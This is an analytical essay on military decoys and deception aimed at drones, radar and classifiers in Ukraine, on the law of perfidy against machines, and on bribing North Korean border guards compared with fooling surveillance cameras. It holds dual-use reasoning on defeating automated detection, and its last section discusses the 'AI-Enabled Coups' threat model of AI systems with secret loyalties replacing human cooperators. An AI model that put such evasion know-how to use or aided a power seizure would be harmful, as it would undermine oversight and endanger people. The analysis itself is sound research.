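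According to Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, a Russian video shows a drone homing in on an inflatable copy of an M270, a tracked rocket launcher. Viktor Talanov, who used to design bouncy castles, made the copy. He adds a heat source to his decoys so that they also look right to a thermal camera. The report refers to Russian drone operators, so a person probably chose this target too.

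Talanov says a decoy is useful even when the operator recognises it, because it creates doubt about what else might be fake. He has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. If an analyst needs three minutes to check each launcher and 15 of the 20 in view are fake, checking them all takes an hour. Decoys take up 45 minutes of that, during which real launchers can drive away.

Two American air-defence officers make a similar case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Ukrainian units set out dummy parts of the Patriot, the American system that defends Ukraine against ballistic missiles, and the officers say these only have to look real on poor video. Jamming and the risk of losing expensive drones have pushed both armies towards cheap ones with low-resolution cameras, and from the height at which these fly, a dummy can look identical to real equipment.

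The article opens with a Russian crew filming a launcher, a generator and a radar. Analysts take them for a Patriot system, and a separate team destroys the radar with attack drones. Russian bloggers notice only later that the interceptor missiles seem to be made of wood. The article sets the scene in eastern Ukraine but gives no date or exact location, so it may be a composite. People choose the target in this account, and their mistake is discovered only after the real unit has had time to fire or move.

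The officers also recommend such decoys against weapons that recognise targets automatically, but they cite no test against such a weapon. Software may detect different faults from those a person would notice. It might classify wooden missiles as real, yet reject a dummy that would convince a person if the paint reflects light unusually.

An American exercise in Alaska shows in more detail how decoys can use up an opponent's resources. Turner Shaw, a US Army officer, describes it in *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The opponent used radio detection to direct its drones. Shaw's soldiers left transmitting radios beside heated, empty tents and made false snowmobile tracks around them. The opponent detected the signal and sent a drone, whose operator saw the heat and the tracks. Sometimes the opponent then launched attack drones at a tent several kilometres from the real positions.

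Agreement between two sensors makes a false alarm less likely only if their errors are independent. Here the same soldiers had produced both the radio signal and the heat, so both sensors were wrong for the same reason. Software that combines data from several sensors could be fooled in the same way.

### Mannequins beside the supply roads

In November 2026 the Ukrainian monitoring channel Exilenova+ published pictures of fake Russian positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. Some were pickup trucks with mock machine guns and uniformed mannequins, imitating the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Others were mannequins in small shelters and dugouts. The video that OBOZ.UA describes shows three such vehicles on a short stretch of road, only one with a figure of a soldier.

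Exilenova+ thought the mannequins were probably meant to fool drones that find targets by themselves. Russian military bloggers claim that Ukraine is using such a drone, the Hornet-2, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The article also says there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. None of the reports describes a strike on a mannequin.

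A mannequin could plausibly fool a detector, since it has the outline and clothing of the soldiers in the training images. The detector's owner could retrain it to reject mannequins, but the more closely they resembled soldiers, the more real soldiers it would miss. A thermal camera would help tell the two apart, because an unheated mannequin is roughly as warm as its surroundings.

The positions may have other purposes that depend on deceiving people. GeekWeek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* suggests that they make a road look better defended, take up Ukrainian commanders' time and cause attackers to reveal their own locations.

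Russian soldiers were also using mannequins well before the Hornet appeared. In October 2024 UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* relayed a Telegraph report of a row of them in a wood, one apparently holding a rocket launcher. They were probably meant to fool the pilots of FPV drones, who steer by live video. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British research institute, noted that Russian soldiers often play dead when such drones are overhead. Mannequins could add to pilots' doubts about whether they are attacking the right target.

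Novyny Donbasu's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті* described similar mannequins in June 2025, again as a way to trick drone operators. It also mentioned that a Russian Lancet attack drone had hit a dummy Leopard 2A6 tank, but did not say whether the operator or software had chosen the target.

### Decoy drones on radar

Russia's decoy drones deceive radar rather than cameras. The Gerbera is made of foam and the Parodiya of wood. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back towards their source, so that a small drone produces an echo like an armed Shahed's. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, said in the Associated Press' *Operation False Target* that each drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. A decoy that matches these measurements can pass for a Shahed, whereas a dummy in front of a camera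 also needs the right shape, colour and texture.

Decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was launching when the Associated Press published its investigation in November 2024. *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) quotes Ihnat's estimate of 50% for February 2025. By December 2025 the share was about 40%, since 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched that month were strike drones, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). Figures from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, imply a share of at most 37% for February 2026. An analyst cited in Militarnyi's *OSINT* estimated 30–40% for May.

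The share of decoys may have fallen further since. In the last full week of November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Decoys and ordinary Shaheds together made up only about 41%.

Decoy drones help an attacker most when the defender is short of interceptors. Suppose Russia launches 60 armed Shahed drones and Ukraine has 60 interceptors that never miss. No drones get through. If Russia adds 40 decoys that look the same on radar, the interceptors will on average hit 36 armed drones and 24 decoys, and 24 armed drones will get through. At $10,000 each, the decoys cost $400,000. The same money would buy only eight more Shaheds at $50,000 each, and then only eight armed drones would get through.

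Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts the price of a decoy drone below $10,000. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so a defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker.

Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the Sting drone, which costs about $2,500. That is roughly the price Frontliner gives for a Gerbera. If half of the Stings miss, Ukraine spends about $5,000 to bring down each decoy, which is still far less than the cost of a missile.

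Ukraine can't safely let the decoys pass, even if it could identify them. Ihnat warns in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* that the decoys can carry explosives. Associated Press describes another type with a camera that shows Russia where the air defences are.

Decoys also make interception rates harder to interpret. Ukraine reported stopping about 83% of all drones in that November week, but a downed foam decoy counts as much as a downed Shahed. The rate was 91% for ordinary Shaheds and decoys together, and 77% for jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster and all count as armed.

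### Maurin's case for decoys aimed at software

Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, argued in a piece published in October 2026 that armies should design decoys for software as well as for commanders. He starts with an episode from January 2025, when he made a radio call from the command post and pretended to be in a trench that his unit hoped to occupy. A drone then filmed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed that Russia held the trench.

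The episode involved people throughout. Maurin argues that the same principle should apply to the automated chain that collects sensor data, classifies objects and speeds up decisions. A decoy with the right heat or radio signals might fool a classifier the first few times. Once the enemy has confirmed examples of the decoy, it can train the classifier to recognise them, much as Ukraine could retrain a detector on striped trucks. Maurin expects the decoy to stop working soon but doesn't know how soon.

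He also argues that a failed decoy may still take up analysts' attention or the classifier's computing capacity before the system rejects it. The first effect is more plausible, because analysts lose time on every object the software passes to them, whereas a decoy rejected in a fraction of a second uses almost no computing capacity. A decoy could still slow the system down if it led a drone to fly closer for a second look.

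Maurin writes that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and that not every targeting chain is automated. He says the false picture and the wasted attention are both hypotheses, because outsiders can't observe what a military classifier decides. He also discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys and would gain if armies took up his proposal.

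Cost is another obstacle. High-end inflatable vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000. A US Javelin missile cost about $217,000 in 2021, so a missile wasted on even the most expensive inflatable costs the attacker more than the decoy cost the defender. A basic FPV drone now costs about $400 without an explosive or special sensor. At that price, a $10,000 decoy would have to draw 25 drones to make the attacker spend as much as the defender. A decoy meant to use up such drones would have to cost a fraction of $400, and Maurin knows of no documented use of heat and radio emitters that cheap.

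A more expensive decoy can still be worthwhile if it protects something valuable. A $10,000 decoy for a $1 million vehicle pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the vehicle by one percentage point. Maurin also counts freedom of movement as a benefit. He points to Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. Its commander called deception a key factor, but his troops also jammed Russian drones and struck their pilots, so it is impossible to say how much the false signals contributed.

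An earlier article in War on the Rocks, which also published Maurin's, suggested that an army could instead use decoys, false signals and odd arrangements of its real equipment to produce a picture that neither software nor people can interpret. It could also add signs of fakery to its genuine signals, so that the enemy has few reliable examples of real ones. In the launcher example, this would lower $a$ instead of raising $q$. This approach has not been publicly tested either.

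### Each side's choice of videos

Russia has an interest in presenting every strike on a launcher as a strike on a real one. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia hit a decoy, and may call a real launcher a decoy after losing it. Suppose Russia hits four real launchers and six decoys, and never fires at another 30 decoys. Russia publishes videos of all ten strikes as successes, while Ukraine reveals the six decoys and doesn't mention the four real launchers. Someone who watched only one side's videos would think that either all of the strikes or none of them hit real launchers, and wouldn't learn about the 30 decoys that Russia ignored or didn't find.

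The number of weapons delivered offers a rough check on Russia's claims of how many it has destroyed. In 2022 an American diplomat told The Washington Post that Russia claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent. According to the Modern War Institute article, Russia said it had destroyed at least five Patriots by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October.

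The two officers say this shows that the decoys worked. It does suggest that some claims were false, but Russian officials may have exaggerated even where no decoy was involved. They may also have counted a single launcher or radar as a whole system, although a battery contains several launchers.

The 42nd Brigade's dummy launcher illustrates the opposite bias. An army can publicise the decoys it has recognised, but it may never find out about the ones that deceive it. Even when it does find out, it has little reason to admit the mistake.

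After an exercise, each side can find out what the other saw. Shaw describes one in which his brigade set up a false command post with dummy equipment and radio transmitters. The team searching for the command post later confirmed that it had found the false one and prepared to jam it, while the real one remained unobserved. This confirmation is better evidence than a strike video, but Shaw chose which exercises to describe, and he says the US Army has no formal process for measuring how well such deception works.

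### Lawful ruses and perfidy

Dummy weapons are legal under Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which permits ruses of war and lists camouflage and decoys as examples. An army that sets out a wooden launcher misleads the enemy about where to shoot, but it doesn't claim any protection under the law.

The same article bans perfidy, which means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, then betraying that trust to kill, injure or capture the enemy. Examples are attacking after pretending to surrender or after disguising a vehicle as an ambulance. Under this rule, a soldier may play dead so that a drone will leave him alone, but not so that he can shoot an approaching enemy. The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty and dispute how much harm a deception must cause to break the ban.

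In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), three legal scholars ask whether the ban on perfidy still applies when the deceived party is a machine. In their main example, a convoy of unmanned vehicles transmits the codes of a medical convoy. The enemy's software classifies it as protected and holds fire, and the convoy then releases attack drones that kill people.

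Article 37 refers to an adversary's "confidence" and to what the adversary is led to "believe". Software has neither confidence nor beliefs, so on a strict reading the ban might not cover this attack unless a person was also deceived. The scholars instead propose a functional test, under which the attack is perfidy if the false signal causes the system to give the protection that the law requires and the attacker deliberately exploits this to cause harm.

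Their strongest argument against allowing armies to fake medical signals is that real ambulances would lose their protection. An army that programs its weapons to respect these signals is vulnerable to anyone who fakes them. If faking them were legal, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore the signals.

Computed patterns make the boundary harder to draw. A pattern that keeps a detector from finding a tank serves the same purpose as camouflage. If a pattern instead made the software label the tank an ambulance, a person would still see only coloured blotches, and no one would have displayed a red cross. Under the functional test, it would still be perfidy if the designers intended that label and the tank's crew used it to attack.

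Intent would be hard to prove. Designers who only wanted to lower the score for "tank" might produce the label "ambulance" by accident, and a state that had wanted that label could claim it was an accident too. The scholars expect investigators to need access to the system and records of its design. They leave open what the law should require when a system that learns by itself produces such a trick that nobody intended.

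## Bribed guards and deceived cameras compared

From the 1990s, many North Koreans paid border guards to let them cross into China or trade across the border. The government has since added fences, cameras and guard posts and punished bribery more harshly, and far fewer people get out. This history shows in some detail how a state can stop its guards from taking bribes. It includes much less about fooling cameras, so the evidence on that comes mainly from tests of patches and disguises.

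### What escapers and traders could buy

North Korea's border with China is about 1,400 kilometres long and follows the Yalu and Tumen rivers. Guards, police and customs officers earned little or nothing and lived on bribes, according to a 2024 Human Rights Watch report. The organisation could not interview anyone inside the country, so it relied on satellite images and interviews with 147 North Koreans who had left, including former officials and traders.

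Many of these bribes bought silence. One former trader hid South Korean rice cookers and cosmetics among legal goods and gave the customs officer whatever the officer asked for, such as money or a sofa. Another rode trains without a travel permit and handed inspectors her identity card with cash or cigarettes underneath.

People could also pay for active help. Around 2015, when tighter security kept smugglers away from the river, guards carried goods across for them, according to Radio Free Asia's *Smuggling at North Korea border slows due to kickbacks for guards*. One source complained that the guards' fees left smugglers little profit. *North Korea's military police drive smuggling, despite crackdown* describes military police who helped smugglers move goods by train and car.

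By 2017, tighter border controls had sharply reduced North Korean security officers' income from bribes. In response, some encouraged residents to use illegal Chinese phones, or even to flee the country, in return for a protection fee, according to *North Korea security personnel run protection racket amid tightened border controls* (2017).

Fooling a camera helps a smuggler much less than bribing a guard does. The camera misses one person or reports something that isn't there, and the smuggler still has to cross the river alone. A bribed guard can warn him about a patrol, tell him to wait an hour or sell him a weapon, and can change the plan if something goes wrong.

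### How North Korea kept its guards from taking bribes

North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 because of the pandemic. That August it created a zone one to two kilometres deep along the northern border and ordered guards to "unconditionally shoot" anyone who entered without permission. Human Rights Watch compared satellite images from before and after the closure, covering 321 kilometres of the border, about a quarter of its length.

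| | 2019 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Border with at least one fence | 230 km | Nearly all 321 km |
| Guard posts | 38 | 6,506 |
| Guard posts, watchtowers and garrisons together | 325 | 6,820 |

Each guard post holds one or two guards, so staffing all the posts at once would take 6,500 to 13,000 people. The government relied heavily on people to close the border, and each additional guard was another person a smuggler might bribe.

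North Korea therefore had to watch the guards too. It reportedly sent more than 2,000 soldiers from the Storm Corps, an elite unit, to patrol parts of the border and stop guards from taking bribes. In June 2020 a guard in the border city of Hyesan reportedly received three years of forced labour for helping a trader get 600 packs of cigarettes to China. State security warned that it would treat smuggling without state approval as "benefiting the enemy", according to *N. Korea uses military law to punish smuggling on border* by Daily NK, a Seoul news site with anonymous sources in North Korea.

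Kang and Ishimaru (2023), reporting for the Japanese news agency ASIAPRESS, relayed a border guard's account of how the system worked. Commanders moved soldiers without warning and told them their post only on the day, so a guard could no longer arrange a time and place with a smuggler. A soldier who caught even one smuggler or escaper could receive leave, a promotion or party membership. Soldiers could also report their superiors anonymously through boxes on the bases.

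Cameras also helped the government supervise its guards. It had finished installing them along the whole border by February 2019, according to Daily NK's *Surveillance cameras installed to cover entire Sino-North Korean border region* (2019). One source said the cameras showed whether guards were asleep or late for patrol, and would make it harder for them to ignore people crossing. But many of the cameras soon broke down. Daily NK suggested they might be of poor quality, or guards might be disabling them to continue their illegal business.

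North Korea installed more cameras and electric fencing along the border during the pandemic, despite chronic power shortages. ASIAPRESS's *Visiting the North Korea-China Border Lockdown* (2026) reports that China reinforced its razor wire and put up new cameras on its own side. NK News' *Surveillance state* uses photographs and satellite images to document China's network of cameras and watchtowers near the border.

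The number of North Koreans reaching South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 229 in 2020 and 63 in 2021. It rose to 196 in 2023, but The Straits Times' *‘Currently impossible’* (2026) reports 63 arrivals in the first half of 2026, over a third fewer than a year earlier. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people cross the border, because most recent arrivals had spent a long time in another country first.

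It's impossible to tell how much of this fall was due to the cameras. They already covered the border for most of 2019, when more than a thousand people still reached the South, although some of those people must have crossed before the installation was complete. The steep drop began in 2020, when North Korea closed its borders and the pandemic made travel through other countries harder. The campaign against bribery also started that year, the shooting order followed in August, and the government built the new guard posts between 2020 and 2023. A former trader told Human Rights Watch that her relative feared the flimsy fence and the electricity less than "a general sense of terror".

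Some of the barriers were also less solid than the government believed. A former soldier said his unit was ordered to build a cement wall before the pandemic but had no cement. The soldiers put up a decoy made of pieces of tree trunk painted with watered-down cement, and told their superiors that the wall was finished.

### Whether bribes and tricks still work there

Some bribes seem to have worked until recently. A source told Daily NK in early 2026 that smugglers used to have "room" to move goods across certain stretches of the border at night while guards kept watch for them. On 31 January the government ordered a halt to this trade, much of it run by state agencies, and threatened to punish the guard unit responsible for any stretch where goods crossed. The source said smugglers could no longer operate even if they had money for bribes.

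Bribery continued on the Chinese side too. Officials began an investigation in Changbai County in late November and disciplined border personnel who had taken bribes and helped smugglers (ASIAPRESS, 2026). Hyesan, across the river, had been the "last stronghold" of smuggling and escape, and its secret police reportedly received a commendation for their crackdown in late 2024 (ASIAPRESS, 2025).

Accounts of a sealed border may also be overstated. NK Insider's *Ministry of State Security and Defense Security Bureau crackdown* says smuggling and the use of Chinese phones continued even though the state reportedly executed some people. The government then sent extra agents with the power to execute people without trial. Brokers still brought in money from abroad, but their fees rose to as much as 50%. A phone call or a money transfer may be easier to hide from the guards than a person on a riverbank.

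There is even less evidence about deceiving cameras. Border forces caught Chinese smugglers trying to get vehicles past their surveillance in late April 2026, according to Daily NK (2026). A patrol could notice a car as easily as a camera could, so the arrests are little evidence about either. None of these accounts mentions a patch or disguise that defeated a border camera, though anyone who had used one successfully would have good reason to keep quiet.

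A face disguise would do little good in the forbidden zone, because anyone there is suspicious. An escaper would have to avoid being detected at all, by guards or cameras. The Straits Times also describes strips of sand along the border that preserve footprints, which a patterned coat would not hide.

China has reportedly installed hundreds of facial-recognition cameras near the border. A disguise might help if the cameras only check for people on a watchlist. But if they compare passers-by with a register of residents, anyone not on the register stands out, so a person escaping would need to pass as a particular resident. How China uses the cameras is not publicly known.

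### Cameras worn by customs officers

When trade through Hyesan resumed in May 2024, customs officers had to wear body cameras. A customs official told Radio Free Asia that officers could no longer take bribes, as reported in *Body cams prevent North Korean customs agents from living off bribes*. The cameras were officially meant to stop people from smuggling in Chinese phones and SIM cards.

During the closure, many officers had borrowed 30,000 yuan (about $4,100) or more at 100% annual interest, expecting to repay it from bribes once trade resumed. If they still refused bribes despite these debts, they must have considered the risk of being filmed serious. However, the account comes from one customs official and one truck driver, and includes no count of bribes before and after.

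The cameras also led some officers to try to transfer to departments where bribes were smaller but easier to accept. Counting bribes only at the customs post would therefore overstate how much corruption the cameras prevented.

These cameras deter the officer by making a recording that a superior might watch, so they don't need to recognise anything. An adversarial patch would be useless against them, because it can't hide a handover of cash from a person who watches the video.

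### When a guard accepts a bribe

A guard who weighs only costs and benefits accepts a bribe when

$$B > pF + c$$

where $B$ is the payment, $p$ the chance that his superiors find out, $F$ the punishment, expressed as the sum he would pay to avoid it, and $c$ the cost to his conscience.

A guard who has a 5% chance of being caught, would pay $5,000 to avoid the punishment and puts the cost to his conscience at $50 will accept any bribe above $300. If the chance rises to 20% and the punishment to $20,000, he wants more than $4,050. If he could also earn a promotion worth $500 by arresting the smuggler, the minimum rises to $4,550, because he gives up the promotion by taking the bribe.

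North Korea's measures affected every part of this sum. The Storm Corps, the cameras and the boxes for anonymous reports raised $p$, and forced labour and executions raised $F$. The daily political lessons that Kang and Ishimaru describe were presumably meant to raise $c$. Moving guards at short notice works differently, because even a guard willing to take the bribe can't arrange where to meet the smuggler.

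The cost to conscience can also be negative. A guard who thinks it wrong to shoot a neighbour may feel better for letting him pass. If that feeling is worth $400 to him, the guard with the 5% chance of discovery would let the neighbour through for nothing, since $250 - $400 is less than zero. Harsh punishment deters mercy as well as corruption, and at the higher risk of discovery the same guard would want at least $3,600.

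### When a trick is worth trying

A trick is worth trying when its success rate times the value of passing exceeds its cost plus the expected penalty for failure:

$$sV > C + (1-s)L$$

Here $s$ is the success rate, $V$ the value of passing, $C$ the cost of the trick and $L$ the penalty if it fails. Solving for $s$ gives the lowest success rate at which the attempt makes sense:

$$s > \frac{C+L}{V+L}$$

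The table shows this rate for someone who values passing at $10,000.

| Penalty for failure | Rate needed if the trick costs $100 | Rate needed if it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 18% |
| $20,000 | 67% | 70% |
| $1 million | 99.0% | 99.1% |

A cheap trick that usually fails may still be worth trying when the penalty is small, but if failure could mean death, the trick has to work almost every time and its price hardly matters. In the corridor test of makeup computed for each wearer's face, the software never recognised 12 of the 20 participants. If the makeup worked as well against a real system, that 60% success rate would justify the attempt only in the first row.

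The user seldom knows $s$. Suppose the penalty is $20,000, the trick costs $100, and the true success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. The average is 60%, below the 67% needed, so the user should not make the attempt. With a reliable test beforehand, the user could go ahead only if the rate was 90%, in which case the attempt would be worth $6,900 on average. The test has an even chance of giving that result, so being able to test is worth $3,450, more than 30 times the price of the trick.

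A guard's promise gives a smuggler some idea in advance of whether he will get through. The guard can agree before the smuggler goes near the river, or refuse while the smuggler can still turn back. The guard may be lying, and asking him is itself a risk, but someone trying to deceive a camera can't find out whether it worked until after walking past it.

Several checks in a row affect bribing guards and deceiving cameras differently. If a trick gets someone past each check 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of passing five is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. A 70% chance of passing all five would require a trick that works about 93% of the time at each check.

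When guards take bribes, more checks mainly mean more payments. Human Rights Watch reports that from January 2022 residents of Hoeryong, another border city, needed approval from additional officials to travel, and each of these officials reportedly expected a bribe. Many traders who could get a permit stopped travelling because the bribes and checkpoint delays cost more than they could earn. Risk also builds up with each check, as it does with cameras, because any guard may break his word. But a smuggler can sometimes pay one senior officer who controls the whole route, while a patch has to fool each camera separately.

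### Knowledge, price and traces

People who want to bribe a guard need to know whom to approach, what he charges and when he is on duty. Neighbours and brokers can tell them. Soldiers who stayed at the same post for years also became familiar to local people, who sometimes gave them meals on credit. Computing a patch requires the model the camera uses or a similar one, but a mask or a painted stripe can be made without either.

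Bribes cost more when the person taking them faces more risk. Something similar happened to brokers' fees for sending money into North Korea, which rose from 30% of the amount sent in 2019 to 50% in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch. A printed pattern costs the same however severe the punishment for wearing it, unless the state also goes after the people who make it. The design is the expensive part, and each further copy needs only ink and cloth.

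Bribing guards and deceiving cameras both leave traces. In early 2025 a woman returned to North Korea after seven years in China and gave interrogators the names, ranks and positions of the soldiers who had helped her cross the Tumen River. Investigators went to the soldiers' brigade and also questioned men who had since left the army, according to Daily NK's *N. Korea launches major crackdown on border guard human trafficking ring* (2025). The article treats the soldiers as traffickers, so she may not have been a willing customer.

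A bribed guard and the person who paid him usually both have a reason to keep quiet, so the bribe can stay secret for years. A disguise involves no such accomplice, but the camera may record the wearer, and the police can search the video again with better software. Anyone who finds the disguise also has physical evidence that its owner meant to avoid the cameras.

### Why a trick might serve as well as a bribe

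A guard can take a bribe and then report the person who paid him. If guards are rewarded for every arrest, he may gain twice. Deceiving a camera doesn't carry this risk, because it involves no agreement that could be broken. The person who made the disguise might tell others about it, but someone who puts on a mask at home doesn't need to tell anybody.

A single trick may also work on every copy of the same system. Someone bribing five guards needs five agreements, and another whenever one of the guards is replaced. Five cameras with the same software, at similar heights and in similar light, will probably all miss the same patch or all detect it. The chance of getting past all five then stays close to 70%, rather than falling to 17% as it would if the cameras failed independently. Rotating guards was very effective against bribery at the border, but moving identical cameras from post to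 post wouldn't make the patch less effective.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the cameras and scenes are alike. At a real border, some cameras will be older, one will face the sun, and a thermal camera may stand beside an ordinary one. The patch then has to fool several different systems, so its chance of success drops towards the figure for independent checks.

Deception can also drain the owner's resources without hiding anyone. Decoys, for example, use up missiles and analysts' time. Bribing a guard doesn't use up resources in this way, but North Korea's response to bribery was enormously expensive because it had to pay for thousands of posts and for soldiers to watch the soldiers in them.

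Tricking cameras could even make bribes cheaper. Where a camera films the guard as well as the border, hiding the traveller from it also protects the guard. If a patch cut the guard's chance of discovery in the earlier example from 20% to 10%, the payment he would want, leaving out the promotion, would fall from $4,050 to $2,050. This assumes that the state relies on software to search the video, since the patch would protect neither of them from a supervisor who watched it.

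### Objections to the comparison, and some replies

A trick that exploits a fault in one model can work on every camera running that model, but it may stop working as soon as the owner retrains the model, because one update can correct every copy. Bribery is harder to stop, since arresting a corrupt guard leaves the next one just as badly paid. Bribery at the border lasted for decades because officials' pay stayed low.

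An owner has to notice a fault before fixing it, and a trick that few people use might go undiscovered for a long time. If its users tell others, more people benefit, but the owner is more likely to hear of it or find examples in the recordings. Bribery can survive much more publicity. Everyone in Hyesan could know that the guards took bribes without the guards becoming less willing to take them.

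Another objection is that people who offer bribes learn from experience, while people who try tricks mostly don't. A smuggler who has paid the same guard ten times knows roughly what to expect. A broker could gain similar experience with a disguise by sending several people past the same cameras. If 20 independent attempts all succeeded, the true success rate would probably be above 86%, because a disguise that worked 86% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

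But the broker would also have to know that the cameras were working. If they had broken down, as many did along the border in 2019, all 20 people would have got through even without the disguise. The broker could find out only by sending other people past without it, and few would agree to go.

Bribery was much more useful than hiding before the crackdown, when a guard could carry a smuggler's goods across the river, and some people reject the analogy for that reason. The advantage is smaller when a guard doesn't know where he will be posted tomorrow, has a camera above him and may earn a promotion by making an arrest. By 2023, bribery had stopped working in most cases for ordinary people at this border, mainly because people, not software, watched the guards. A fair comparison is therefore between a trick with an unknown success rate and a bribe that guards may no longer accept.

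Machine surveillance still relies on people who could take a bribe, because someone has to install the cameras, repair them, manage the watchlist and respond to alerts. If border guards did disable cameras in 2019, a smuggler with money could get past one without deceiving it. But the state can place these jobs far from the border and give them to a few trusted people, who are much harder for an escaper to reach than the guard at the river.

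The evidence from Ukraine also needs care, because Russia and Ukraine are not weak actors. They can paint hundreds of trucks and see how many come back, or recover software from a crashed drone and pay engineers to study it. Weak actors, such as a family trying to leave North Korea, can do none of this. They can copy a design that an army has developed, but it was made for use on a truck against a particular drone, and they cannot check whether it works against the camera they face.

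### Rulers who no longer need human cooperation

The comparison matters for the argument about power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Even dictators rely on other people, since an army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants. These people can refuse orders, stall or leak information, as well as take bribes. If AI systems could do their work, the paper warns, leaders could have a workforce loyal to them alone. This could help a head of state or another small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

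North Korea's border shows how much a ruler may have to do to make people cooperate. To stop guards from taking bribes to keep quiet, the government had to move them around, reward them, threaten them and send other soldiers to watch them. It also had to trust soldiers who might report that a wall of painted tree trunks was made of cement. Reliable machines would spare it much of this trouble, although so far the cameras there have only supplemented the guards.

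An adversarial input can fool a machine, but the machine still follows its owner's orders. A drone that misses a striped truck will attack the next truck it recognises. The pattern protects only the people or vehicles that carry it, and only while it works. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd protect everyone in it, including people who know nothing about adversarial patches, and may persuade other units to refuse too.

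Adversarial inputs can weaken the assumption that machines will find and identify the people a ruler wants to control. Even then, the machines' owner may be able to compensate, sometimes just by sending them out again, which wouldn't help a ruler whose army refuses to fight. If a drone detects 80% of people in disguise on each flight and its errors are independent, three flights will find more than 99% of them. If the disguise fools the same software every time, extra flights don't help, and the owner needs a different sensor or a better model.

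Patches and decoys also can't counter most of the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. They worry about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence. Wearing a patterned coat has no effect on these systems, or on two further dangers they discuss: AI systems with secret loyalties and powerful systems that only a few people can use.

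Tricks might still lead a system's owner to rely somewhat on people again. An owner who loses missiles to decoys, or whose system keeps identifying the wrong person, may assign someone to confirm each alert. That person could refuse, take a bribe or warn the target. But if a system raised 10,000 alerts a day and each check took two minutes, about 42 people working eight-hour shifts could check them all. A ruler would find it far easier to select, pay and watch 42 people than the thousands of guards needed for a quarter of North Korea's northern border. A ruler who didn't mind hitting the wrong people could also do without the check.
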